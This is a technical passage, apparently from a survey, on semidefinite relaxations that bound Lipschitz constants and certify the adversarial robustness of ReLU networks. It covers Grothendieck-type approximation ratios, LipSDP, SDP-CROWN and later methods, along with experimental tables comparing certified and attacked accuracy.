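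To attain it, let y₁ and y₂ be independent random signs and set t₀ = y₁, t₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and t₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2. The ratio is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. The ReLU relaxation with exact activation constraints gave the same overestimate for these two neurons.

In the ℓ2 norm, the true constant for this network is again 2, and the relaxation is exact because a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, so no off-diagonal entry of the quadratic form is negative. A gap appears with three neurons whose vectors aᵢ have length 1 and point 120° apart. These vectors sum to zero, so t₀ drops out, leaving a quarter of the squared length of t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + t₃a₃. Up to scaling, this is the maximum-cut problem on a triangle. F is 1, but the relaxed value of F² is 1.125, so the Lipschitz bound is 1.061.

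### The two factors are the best possible

The function

f(x) = |b₁·x| + … + |bₖ·x|

is a ReLU network with 2k neurons, because |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of f over inputs of norm 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, this is the maximum of y₁(b₁·x) + … + yₖ(bₖ·x) over vectors x and y of signs. By choosing the vectors bⱼ we can obtain any bilinear sign problem. The relaxation for the network also has the same value as the relaxation of the bilinear problem, since the two neurons of a pair have opposite vectors aᵢ and the variable t₀ cancels. Some networks therefore have ratios arbitrarily close to K_G, even when we compare the relaxed value with the true Lipschitz constant instead of F.

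For |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, the true constant is 2 and the relaxed value is 2√2, a ratio of 1.414. The two-neuron network equals x₁ plus half of this function. The linear part x₁ adds 1 to both the true and the relaxed value, which lowers the ratio to 1.207.

In the ℓ2 norm, vectors bⱼ spread evenly over a sphere give the worst case, as they did for Nesterov's theorem. The ratio of the Lipschitz bounds approaches 1.111 with two inputs, 1.155 with three and 1.253 as the number of inputs grows.

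Other efficient methods can hardly do better. Wang and colleagues prove that computing F for the ℓ∞ norm is MAXSNP-hard, so for some constant above 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that ratio unless P = NP. They also cite sharper results on the underlying sign problems. Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket proved that it is NP-hard to beat √(π/2) in the ℓ2 case, and Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved the corresponding result for K_G under the Unique Games Conjecture. These limits also apply to true Lipschitz constants, through the network of absolute values. For deeper networks, known hardness results rule out every constant ratio for the true Lipschitz constant under standard complexity assumptions, but they do not settle whether a constant ratio is possible for F.

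### Training a network against the bound

The ℓ∞ relaxation was used for certificates before anyone connected it with Grothendieck's constant. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used it to bound the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. This difference is negative at the original input. Changing every pixel by at most ε raises the difference by at most ε times the relaxed value, so the input is safe if the original difference plus this bound is below zero.

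The semidefinite program depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes works for every test image. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and each program took about ten minutes to solve, so a whole network took roughly eight hours.

The dual makes it possible to include the bound in training. For any vector c with one entry per variable, the relaxed maximum of ⟨M, P⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices P with diagonal entries at most 1 is no larger than

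D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + the sum of the positive entries of c,

where D is the number of variables and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. Raghunathan and colleagues adjust c together with the weights. Each training step needs only the leading eigenvectors of a few matrices, and the current c always proves a valid bound.

They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and allowed a change of ε = 0.1 per pixel. The network they trained against the bound misclassified 4.2% of the unmodified test images. An iterative gradient-based attack raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%. On networks trained in other ways, the certificate could guarantee almost nothing. The following comparison uses a second network, trained against Zico Kolter and Eric Wong's linear-programming bound.

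| Network trained against | Error under attack | Semidefinite upper bound | Linear-programming upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The true worst-case error of the second network lies between 22% and 26%, far below the semidefinite bound of 93%. This is consistent with Grothendieck's inequality, which compares the relaxed value only with F. Computing F exactly would increase each certified radius by a factor of at most 1.78. Any further loss comes from using F in place of the network's actual behaviour near each image.

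### Measured ratios for one hidden layer

Wang and colleagues showed that their ℓ∞ program gives the same value as Raghunathan and colleagues' program, and they supplied the guarantee that program lacked. They implemented the relaxations in a tool called GeoLIP and applied it to MNIST networks with 8 to 256 hidden neurons. For 8 and 16 neurons they also computed F by trying every slope pattern. For larger networks they sampled 200,000 inputs and took the largest gradient norm, which is only a lower bound on F.

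| Hidden neurons | ℓ∞ relaxed value | ℓ∞ comparison | Quotient | ℓ2 relaxed value | ℓ2 comparison | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 (exact) | 1.055 | 6.531 | 6.527 (exact) | 1.001 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 (exact) | 1.057 | 8.801 | 8.799 (exact) | 1.000 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 253.89 (sampled) | 1.133 | 12.573 | 11.901 (sampled) | 1.056 |
| 128 | 346.27 | 266.22 (sampled) | 1.301 | 15.205 | 13.030 (sampled) | 1.167 |
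| 256 | 425.04 | 306.98 (sampled) | 1.385 | 18.590 | 14.610 (sampled) | 1.272 |

Where F is known, the relaxation is within 6% of it in the ℓ∞ norm and almost exact in the ℓ2 norm. The last quotient, 1.272, exceeds the theoretical limit of 1.253 because sampling missed the maximum. By the theorem, F must be at least 18.590/1.2533, or 14.83. Worse sampling, as well as a looser relaxation, may therefore explain why the quotients grow with network size.

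Multiplying the norms of the two weight layers gives a bound with much less computation. For 256 neurons, this bound is 2,697 in the ℓ∞ norm, over six times the relaxed value, but 35.7 in the ℓ2 norm, less than twice the relaxed value.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, reached the ℓ2 bound by a different route. Their method, LipSDP, applies the S-procedure to changes instead of values. Let h be the change in the input and zᵢ the change in the activation of neuron i. Because the slope lies between 0 and 1,

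zᵢ(wᵢ·h − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest number ρ such that

ρ‖h‖² − (vᵀz)² − 2Σ λᵢzᵢ(wᵢ·h − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for all h and z.

Then (vᵀz)² ≤ ρ‖h‖² for every actual change, and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. For the network with two neurons, λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and ρ = 4 work. Writing y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂, the left-hand side becomes

2(y₁ − z₁)² + 2(y₂ − z₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²,

so the method proves the exact constant 2.

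The underlying quadratic problem has one indefinite constraint per neuron, with zero on the right-hand side, like the ReLU equation, and none of the general theorems covers it. But Wang and colleagues show that for one hidden layer this problem is equivalent to the problem over slope patterns, and that LipSDP is its dual. In their experiments, LipSDP and the sign relaxation gave identical values.

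We can also verify this equality directly. Fix a random vector h with mean square length 1 and a random number t₀ with mean square 1. In the relaxation of either problem, neuron i can contribute at most half of

E[t₀(aᵢ·h)] + √E[(aᵢ·h)²].

In the sign problem, this follows from sᵢ = (t₀ + tᵢ)/2. In LipSDP's problem, the constraint keeps the root mean square of zᵢ − wᵢ·h/2 at or below that of wᵢ·h/2. Adding the contributions and maximising over h and t₀ gives the same Lipschitz bound in both cases, so the factor √(π/2) also applies to LipSDP, even though its constraints are indefinite.

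This guarantee applies to LipSDP-Neuron, the version with one multiplier per neuron. A cheaper version, LipSDP-Layer, uses the same multiplier for a whole layer and has no constant ratio. For example, the network

max(0, 10x₁)/10 + 10·max(0, x₂/10)

equals max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and has Lipschitz constant √2. The second neuron's output weight of 10 forces the common multiplier to be at least 50. The first neuron's input weight of 10 then forces ρ above 2,500, so the bound exceeds 50. With separate multipliers, the rescaling has no effect.

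Fazlyab and colleagues present a third version, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate, but it is not sound. It adds the inequality

(zᵢ − zⱼ)(wᵢ·h − wⱼ·h − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≥ 0

for pairs of neurons. The similar constraint in DeepSDP compares the values of two neurons at the same input, and there it is valid. Here zᵢ and zⱼ are changes, and the two neurons may start on different sides of the kink. Take f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Both neurons have weight 1, so the inequality becomes −(z₁ − z₂)² ≥ 0 and forces z₁ = z₂. The method would accept any positive number as a Lipschitz constant, although f rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Wang and colleagues credit Patricia Pauli and co-authors with discovering that this version fails. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron in order to avoid the problem.

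Much of the later work aims to reduce computation time. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons in one hidden layer and 735 seconds for 3,000. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large matrix constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones, which saves time mainly in deep networks. This leaves the bound unchanged, so the guarantee for one hidden layer still holds. A faster method with a looser bound would need its own proof of a ratio. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but reports severe scaling problems for deep and wide networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) still counts semidefinite programs among the leading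 efficient methods for training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

### Slope patterns that no input produces

The guarantee compares the relaxed value with F, which may be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x and has constant 1, but F is 2 because its maximum requires both neurons to be active at once, which never happens. With two identical neurons, as in max(0, x) − max(0, x), the true constant is 0 and F is 1. The relaxation also gives 1, so it equals F even though its ratio to the true constant is infinite.

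For the classifier with 500 such pairs and a constant margin of 10, the Lipschitz bound is even looser than the ReLU relaxation. Over the box of radius 1 around zero, it proves only that the margin is at least 10 − 500 = −490, while the ReLU relaxation proves that it is at least −240.

The two constants agree if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, because Wx + b can then take any value and each slope pattern occurs at some input. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as neurons. The MNIST networks above have 784 inputs and at most 500 hidden neurons, so for them F is probably the true global constant. For 8 neurons, the largest sampled gradient norm equals F to the printed precision in both norms.

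However, the input that produces the worst pattern may be far from any image. For example, the function x + max(0, 100(x − 10)) has a global Lipschitz constant of 101, but its slope is 1 for all x below 10. With a margin of 1 at x = 0, the global constant certifies a radius about a hundred times too small.

We can reduce this loss without giving up the guarantee. If the activation ranges show that a neuron is always active or always inactive within the input set, we can fix its slope at 1 or 0. The fixed neurons add a constant vector to As, and multiplying this vector by t₀ turns the problem back into one over signs. The form remains positive semidefinite in the ℓ2 case and bilinear in the ℓ∞ case, so both factors still hold. In the example, fixing the second neuron's slope at 0 gives the correct local constant of 1. However, the semidefinite program now depends on the input, so we can no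 longer solve it once for all test images.

### A guarantee on the radius itself

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a guarantee for the yes-or-no question of whether an input is safe, without using Lipschitz constants. It applies to classifiers that predict the sign of a quadratic polynomial in n inputs. Given an input and an ℓ∞ radius δ, the algorithm either proves the input safe within δ or, with high probability, finds a change of at most C√(ln n)·δ that alters the prediction, where C is a fixed constant.

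The algorithm solves the relaxation for the box with radius δ. If the relaxed maximum is negative, the input is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm draws a Gaussian vector with the means and second moments of the relaxed solution. The average objective value over such draws equals the relaxed maximum, which is at least zero, and each draw reaches this average with probability above a fixed constant. All entries stay within C√(ln n)·δ with high probability, so a few draws are enough to find one that meets both conditions.

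The proof of the logarithmic theorem shrinks the vector to make it feasible. Awasthi and colleagues accept a larger radius instead, so their theorem allows linear and constant terms. The certified radius is at least 1/(C√(ln n)) times the true radius. They think a better order is unlikely because it would improve the logarithmic ratio for quadratic forms with a zero diagonal.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues use max(0, y) = (y + |y|)/2 to write the rival's lead as a linear function plus some absolute values minus others. The added absolute values lead to a bilinear objective. The relaxation evaluates the subtracted ones at the mean of the random input, but they can be much larger at a sampled input away from the mean. The proof therefore works only under certain conditions on the relaxed solution, and they leave open whether a guarantee can be based on the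 network itself.

The same relaxation also gives an attack. On a network with 1,024 hidden neurons and δ = 0.3, it found successful changes for 297 of 300 MNIST images on which a standard gradient-based attack had succeeded, and for 244 of 800 on which that attack had failed. Each program took about 200 seconds.

### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of a slope from the first layer and a slope from the second. In the ℓ∞ norm, each product is also multiplied by a sign yⱼ, so the objective has degree three. In the ℓ2 norm, the squared objective has degree four. The theorems of Nesterov and Grothendieck cover only degree two. Wang and colleagues relate the ℓ∞ problem to the cut norm of a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers. Whether this norm has a constant-factor approximation is an open question. The tables from networks have a special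 structure, but no one has yet used it to prove a guarantee.

LipSDP and GeoLIP keep the degree at two by treating the changes in every layer as variables. Each neuron again contributes one indefinite constraint, but the equivalence with a sign problem of degree two no longer holds. The resulting bounds are valid, but they have no known ratio. Wang and colleagues tested networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer in the ℓ∞ norm:

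| Hidden layers | Relaxed value | Largest sampled gradient norm | Quotient | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529.42 | 311.88 | 1.70 | 9,024 |
| 6 | 5,156.5 | 1,168.8 | 4.41 | 14.2 million |
| 7 | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 | 7.37 | 82.4 million |

The relaxation improves on the product of norms by a factor of nearly 10,000 for seven hidden layers. The quotients do not measure the relaxation's looseness alone, because sampling may miss the largest gradient and F may exceed the true constant. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxed value stays within a constant factor of F for deeper networks.

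## Gaps measured on random problems and trained networks

The worst cases in the previous sections use carefully chosen matrices and weights. Experiments can measure how loose the relaxation is on more ordinary problems, including deep networks, where no theorem bounds the gap.

### Random quadratic problems

He et al. generated random problems with 10 variables and between 5 and 100 constraints. They solved 1,000 problems of each of four types for every number of constraints. The types differed in whether one constraint matrix or 10% of them were indefinite, and in whether the remaining matrices, all positive semidefinite, had full rank or rank one. They used the same four types for minimising ‖x‖² subject to xᵀAₖx ≥ 1 and for maximising an indefinite form subject to xᵀAₖx ≤ 1.

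They estimated the true optimum by rounding the relaxed solution. For each problem, they drew 100 random vectors, rescaled each to satisfy the constraints, and kept the best. The measured ratio is therefore an upper bound on the true ratio.

| Semidefinite matrices | Indefinite matrices | Measured ratio, minimisation | Measured ratio, maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | One | Very small | Close to 1 |
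| Rank one | One | Moderate | Close to 1 |
| Full rank | 10% | Large | Somewhat larger |
| Rank one | 10% | Large | Somewhat larger |

For one indefinite constraint and 100 others, the worst-case bound is about 3.2 billion for the minimisation. For the maximisation it is at most 24.1, because μ cannot exceed 10 in 10 variables. The average measured ratios were far below the worst case but still appeared to grow with the number of constraints as the theorems predict. Luo and colleagues had earlier simulated the minimisation with only positive semidefinite matrices, and He and colleagues describe the ratios in those simulations as typically close to 1.

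The proof of the minimisation bound suggests that rank-one matrices give larger ratios because their constraint values are often close to zero. For a full-rank matrix, the constraint value is a weighted sum of ten squares, which is rarely that small.

The large values for 10% indefinite constraints may come partly from the rounding. In the minimisation, a draw that makes an indefinite form negative cannot be scaled to satisfy that constraint. If ten indefinite forms were each positive independently in half of the draws, only one draw in 1,024 would be usable, and 100 draws would usually contain none. The maximisation avoids this problem because a negative value satisfies the constraint.

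### The bracket between an attack and a relaxation

For a neural network, an attack takes the place of rounding and bounds the smallest margin from above, while the relaxation bounds it from below. If the attack reaches a margin of 2 and the relaxed minimum is −1, the true minimum lies between −1 and 2. The additive gap of the relaxation is then at most 3, and it would be zero if the true minimum were −1.

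Most studies report this bracket as two percentages of test images. Verified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies. Its upper limit is the share that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Images counted in the second share but not the first are undecided, either because the relaxation is too loose to certify them or because the attack missed a change that would cause a misclassification.

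These percentages measure neither a ratio nor the size of an additive gap. A lower bound of −0.01 leaves an image undecided, just as a lower bound of −100 does. The percentages also depend on how many images have true margins close to zero, because even a small gap prevents a certificate for those images.

### Semidefinite bounds for larger networks

Several research teams first tried to make the full semidefinite relaxation faster or tighter. Sumanth Dathathri and co-authors developed a memory-efficient method in 2020, and Ben Batten and co-authors added linear constraints in 2021. In 2023, Hong-Ming Chiu and Richard Zhang published a solver that represents the relaxed matrix by low-rank factors. According to *SDP-CROWN*, solving the relaxation still took too much computation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

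SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, uses a semidefinite bound within a faster method called bound propagation. Bound propagation works backwards from the margin, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU function with a linear function that lies above or below it, as the bound requires. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and its minimum over the input set is easy to compute.

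These linear replacements are valid on a box, so if the input set is a ball, the method has to enclose it in one. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear function but derives its constant term from a semidefinite relaxation over the ball, which adds only one multiplier per layer.

For a single ReLU layer acting directly on a ball of radius ρ around zero, let p be the vector of slopes with all positive entries set to zero. The constant term is −ρ‖p‖₁ for the box and −ρ‖p‖₂ for the ball, where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖p‖₂ is the Euclidean length. The first norm is at most √n times the second, so using the ball improves the constant term by a factor of at most √n. The improvement reaches √n if all entries of p are equal and nonzero, and disappears if only one entry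 is nonzero. The paper's experimental section describes the factor as "at least" √n, which reverses the inequality in the theorem.

The bound on the whole objective improves by less. Consider minimising

−max(0, x₁) − … − max(0, xₙ)

over the unit ball, where the true minimum is −√n. Both methods use slopes of −1/2, and the linear part contributes −√n/2. The constant term is −n/2 for bound propagation and −√n/2 for SDP-CROWN. With n = 100, the two lower bounds are −55 and −10. The constant term has improved tenfold and the bound by a factor of 5.5, which is enough to make it exact.

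No such theorem covers deeper networks, because each layer needs its own ball. SDP-CROWN computes each ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If these norms are large, the balls soon become too large to be useful.

The researchers tested nine networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they used the first 200 test images and limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that lowers the margin and brings it back within the limit if the change is too large. The table shows six of the networks. Its neuron counts include inputs and outputs, so the first network has only 200 hidden neurons.

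| Network | Neurons | Radius | Correct under attack | SDP-CROWN | Product of norms | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 77% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 0.094 | 50.5% | 46% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 0.094 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 0% |
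| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 0.031 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% |

SDP-CROWN leaves between 3% and 10% of the images undecided on eight of the nine networks. It leaves 21.5% undecided on the smallest network, but the radius used there is more than three times as large as any other, so the table does not show how the gap depends on network size. The Lipschitz bound from the product of norms comes surprisingly close to SDP-CROWN on the MNIST networks.

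For the smallest network, the experiments also included the full semidefinite relaxation, solved with Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver. This relaxation certified 53% of the images and took about 18 minutes per image. A linear relaxation with the same activation ranges certified only 9%. Most of the gap on this network therefore seems to come from the simplifications in SDP-CROWN, and very little from the semidefinite relaxation itself.

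The 53% figure may be unreliable, however. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same network at the same radius, but reports that only 50.5% of the images remained correct under attack. A sound method cannot certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so the two figures cannot both be right if they refer to the same weights and images.

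### Solvers that stop early

Such a conflict may arise when a solver stops before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early cannot invalidate a certificate from SDP-CROWN, because the method optimises multipliers, but its 300 gradient steps may leave the bound looser than necessary. The measured gap then includes this extra looseness.

A low-rank solver instead searches for the relaxed matrix Y as a narrow matrix times its transpose. This makes the convex relaxation nonconvex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there certifies nothing until multipliers are used to confirm that the solution is globally optimal.

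Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, describe such a check for a tighter relaxation. In their problem, many sets of multipliers fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail to prove optimality even when the solution is optimal. They therefore search the suitable sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix. If this eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is optimal. The search is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation, so the faster solver does not yet make the whole procedure fast.

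### How training affects the gap

The nine networks in the SDP-CROWN experiments are atypical because the researchers retrained them to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This keeps the balls small from layer to layer but lowers accuracy. The fully connected MNIST network classifies only 79% of unmodified images correctly, and the large CIFAR-10 network 74%.

Chiu and colleagues added five networks without this kind of training and found much larger gaps. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which is usually tilted and may be long in some directions and narrow in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. After suitable scaling of the coordinates, the enclosure can be too wide by a factor equal to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the largest factor by which it stretches a vector to the smallest. If these factors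 are 10 and 0.1, the enclosure can be 100 times too wide in the original ellipsoid's narrowest direction.

Their new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. A direct semidefinite bound over this set would require a number σ and nonnegative multipliers λ such that

σI − DWᵀ·diag(λ)·WD ⪰ 0,

where W is the weight matrix, D contains the semiaxes of the previous layer's ellipsoid, and diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of λ. Enforcing this for a large layer is too expensive. The method therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, a weighted form of diagonal dominance. In each row of the matrix product, the diagonal entry plus a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries must not exceed σ. The resulting bound is looser than the full semidefinite bound would be, but it is still valid. The method also optimises the slopes, which SDP-CROWN takes from bound propagation.

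Chiu and colleagues tested both methods on all 14 networks. They also combined the new method with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases by whether selected neurons are active or inactive and bounds each case separately. The combined method had 150 seconds per image. The following ranges are the differences between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, in percentage points.

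| Method | Nine networks with Lipschitz training | Five networks without it |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-CROWN | 3 to 18 | 38.5 to 65.5 |
| New method | 0.5 to 7 | 8 to 29 |
| New method with branch-and-bound | 0 to 2 | 2 to 14.5 |

If branch-and-bound certifies an image that the new method alone could not, the image has no adversarial example and the new method's bound was too loose. On one MNIST network, 98% of the images withstood the attack and the new method certified 69%, which left 29% undecided. Branch-and-bound raised the certified share to 86.5%, so loose bounds account for at least 17.5 of those 29 percentage points. The cause of the remaining 11.5 is unknown.

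The networks in the two columns also differ in architecture and radius, so the difference between the columns is not due to training alone. The closest comparison is between two MNIST networks, both named CNN-small. The first was trained normally and the second adversarially, with attacked images as training examples. The new method leaves 29 percentage points undecided for the first and 8 for the second, even though the second has the larger radius (0.25 versus 0.15). SDP-CROWN leaves 56 points undecided for the first and 65.5 for the second, so adversarial training does not make a network easier to certify for every method.

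### Width and depth

To isolate the effect of network size, Zhang and colleagues used networks small enough that they could solve each problem exactly. They formulated each problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a binary variable records whether a neuron is active. They then compared the relaxations with the true optimum, so the result does not depend on the strength of an attack.

The networks had two inputs and random weights and biases between −1 and 1. One series varied the number of neurons in a single hidden layer, and the other varied the number of hidden layers, with four neurons in each. Both series included 100 networks of each size. The standard semidefinite relaxation became looser as width or depth increased. Since the weights were random, the experiment does not show whether trained networks behave the same way.

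In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ziye Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi tested the standard relaxation and a stronger one with additional constraints, or cuts, on networks trained on the Iris data set. The data set contains four measurements per flower for flowers of three species. They allowed each measurement to change by up to 0.15 in the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and by up to 0.075 in those with 15.

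| Hidden layers | Radius | Certified by the standard relaxation | Certified with cuts | Trace gap of the standard relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 0.0000005 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0% | 80% | 31 |
| 15 | 0.075 | 0% | 100% | 514 |

The trace gap is the total variance of the entries in the random vector that solves the relaxation. When the vector is constant, the gap is zero and the relaxation is exact. The gap is nearly zero with five layers but grows rapidly with depth.

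The relaxation with cuts certified every input to the deepest network, so all of them were safe. The standard relaxation certified none, so its failure was entirely due to looseness. The standard results alone could not have shown this. The radius changes along with depth between 10 and 15 layers, but not between 5 and 10. The sample seems very small, since the plots show five inputs per network and all the percentages are multiples of 20.

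Richard Zhang's exactness experiments also showed a sharp change between one layer and two. The networks in the SDP-CROWN experiments were trained to limit how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation, which may make those results look more favourable to deep networks.

### Perturbation size

At radius zero, the input set contains only the original image, and every method can return that image's exact margin. As the radius grows, more neurons can switch between active and inactive, and their linear or quadratic descriptions become looser. Comparing methods at a single radius can therefore misrepresent how much they differ.

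Both SDP-CROWN and its successor report tests that vary the radius on a fixed network. The first set averages the lower bound on the margin over 90 problems (10 images with nine rival classes each). The second uses 180 problems from 20 images. At small radii, the methods give similar bounds. At larger radii, the bound from ordinary bound propagation deteriorates fastest. On networks without Lipschitz training, SDP-CROWN's bound also falls much faster than its successor's.

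Chiu and colleagues call the radius at which the average bound reaches zero the average certified radius, but it can differ from the average of the images' certified radii. Suppose the lower bounds for two images are 1 − r and 9 − 3r at radius r. Their certified radii are 1 and 3, with an average of 2, but the average bound, 5 − 2r, reaches zero at r = 2.5.

### Added constraints

Some of the largest improvements came from adding constraints to the relaxation, with the same network and radius. Zhang and colleagues use a relaxation that Robin Brown and co-authors studied in 2022. It requires the average product of any two nonnegative variables to be nonnegative. These products include the four discussed earlier for each pair of neurons and those involving the distances of the inputs from their limits.

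The latter products matter in the two-neuron example with inputs between −ε and ε, where the four products alone still allowed a value of 2.25ε. In the random vector that attained this value, the average of (ε + x₂)(z₁ − y₁) is −ε²/8. Neither factor is ever negative in a true run of the network, so the tighter relaxation excludes this vector.

In the experiments that varied network width and depth, the tighter relaxation matched the true optimum in all but two instances. The standard relaxation became looser on the same networks, so network size alone does not determine the gap. The low-rank solver found the optimum of the tighter relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is usually exact for larger, trained networks. Computation is a major obstacle. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden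 layers of 11 neurons each.

Ma and Sojoudi instead limit the variance of the random vector directly. If a combination u of the variables lies between l and r, its variance is at most (r − l)²/4. They divide the range of u into shorter intervals, each of which allows less variance, and look for a linear constraint that is valid for all the intervals but excludes the current relaxed solution. They choose a u that has a large variance in the current solution. For 15 layers, this method certified 60% of the inputs with 5 dividing points and 100% with 20. They also tested a penalty method, which reduced the trace gap on the 10- and 15-layer networks but did not certify any of their inputs, so a smaller variance does not guarantee a useful bound.

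Their paper also concludes that multiplying linear constraints cannot reduce the gap, but the proof covers only the product of a neuron's z − y with itself, which is a square and so already has a nonnegative average. Products for different neurons are not redundant. Including them closed the gap for two identical neurons in the earlier example, and they are part of the relaxation that Zhang and colleagues found to be almost always exact.

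### Comparison with the logarithmic bound

The fully connected MNIST network has 601 constraints, three for each of its 200 hidden neurons and one for the ball. The sharpest logarithmic formula then gives a ratio of 18.9. The large CIFAR-10 network has about 62,500 hidden neurons and 187,000 constraints, for which the formula gives 32.3. By the threshold rule, these ratios would guarantee a certificate only if OPT were at most 5.3% of the threshold for the MNIST network and 3.1% for the CIFAR-10 network. Of the images that withstood the attack, SDP-CROWN certified 60% on the MNIST network and 88% on the CIFAR-10 network.

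The logarithmic theorem does not apply to ReLU networks, because their constraints violate its premises and the ratio itself has no meaning for safe inputs. This comparison therefore does not show that the theorem is too pessimistic for networks. Neither a small gap on a ReLU network nor the infinite ratio for two identical neurons is evidence for or against it. For the larger network, the comparison also does not measure the full semidefinite relaxation, because SDP-CROWN uses a bound that takes less computation.

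A measured ratio can be compared with a theorem only if the theorem's premises hold. They hold for the random maximisation problems with one indefinite constraint, where the bound is at most 24.1 and the measured ratios are close to 1. They also hold for Lipschitz bounds with one hidden layer, where comparison with the theorem revealed an error in the sampled comparison value.
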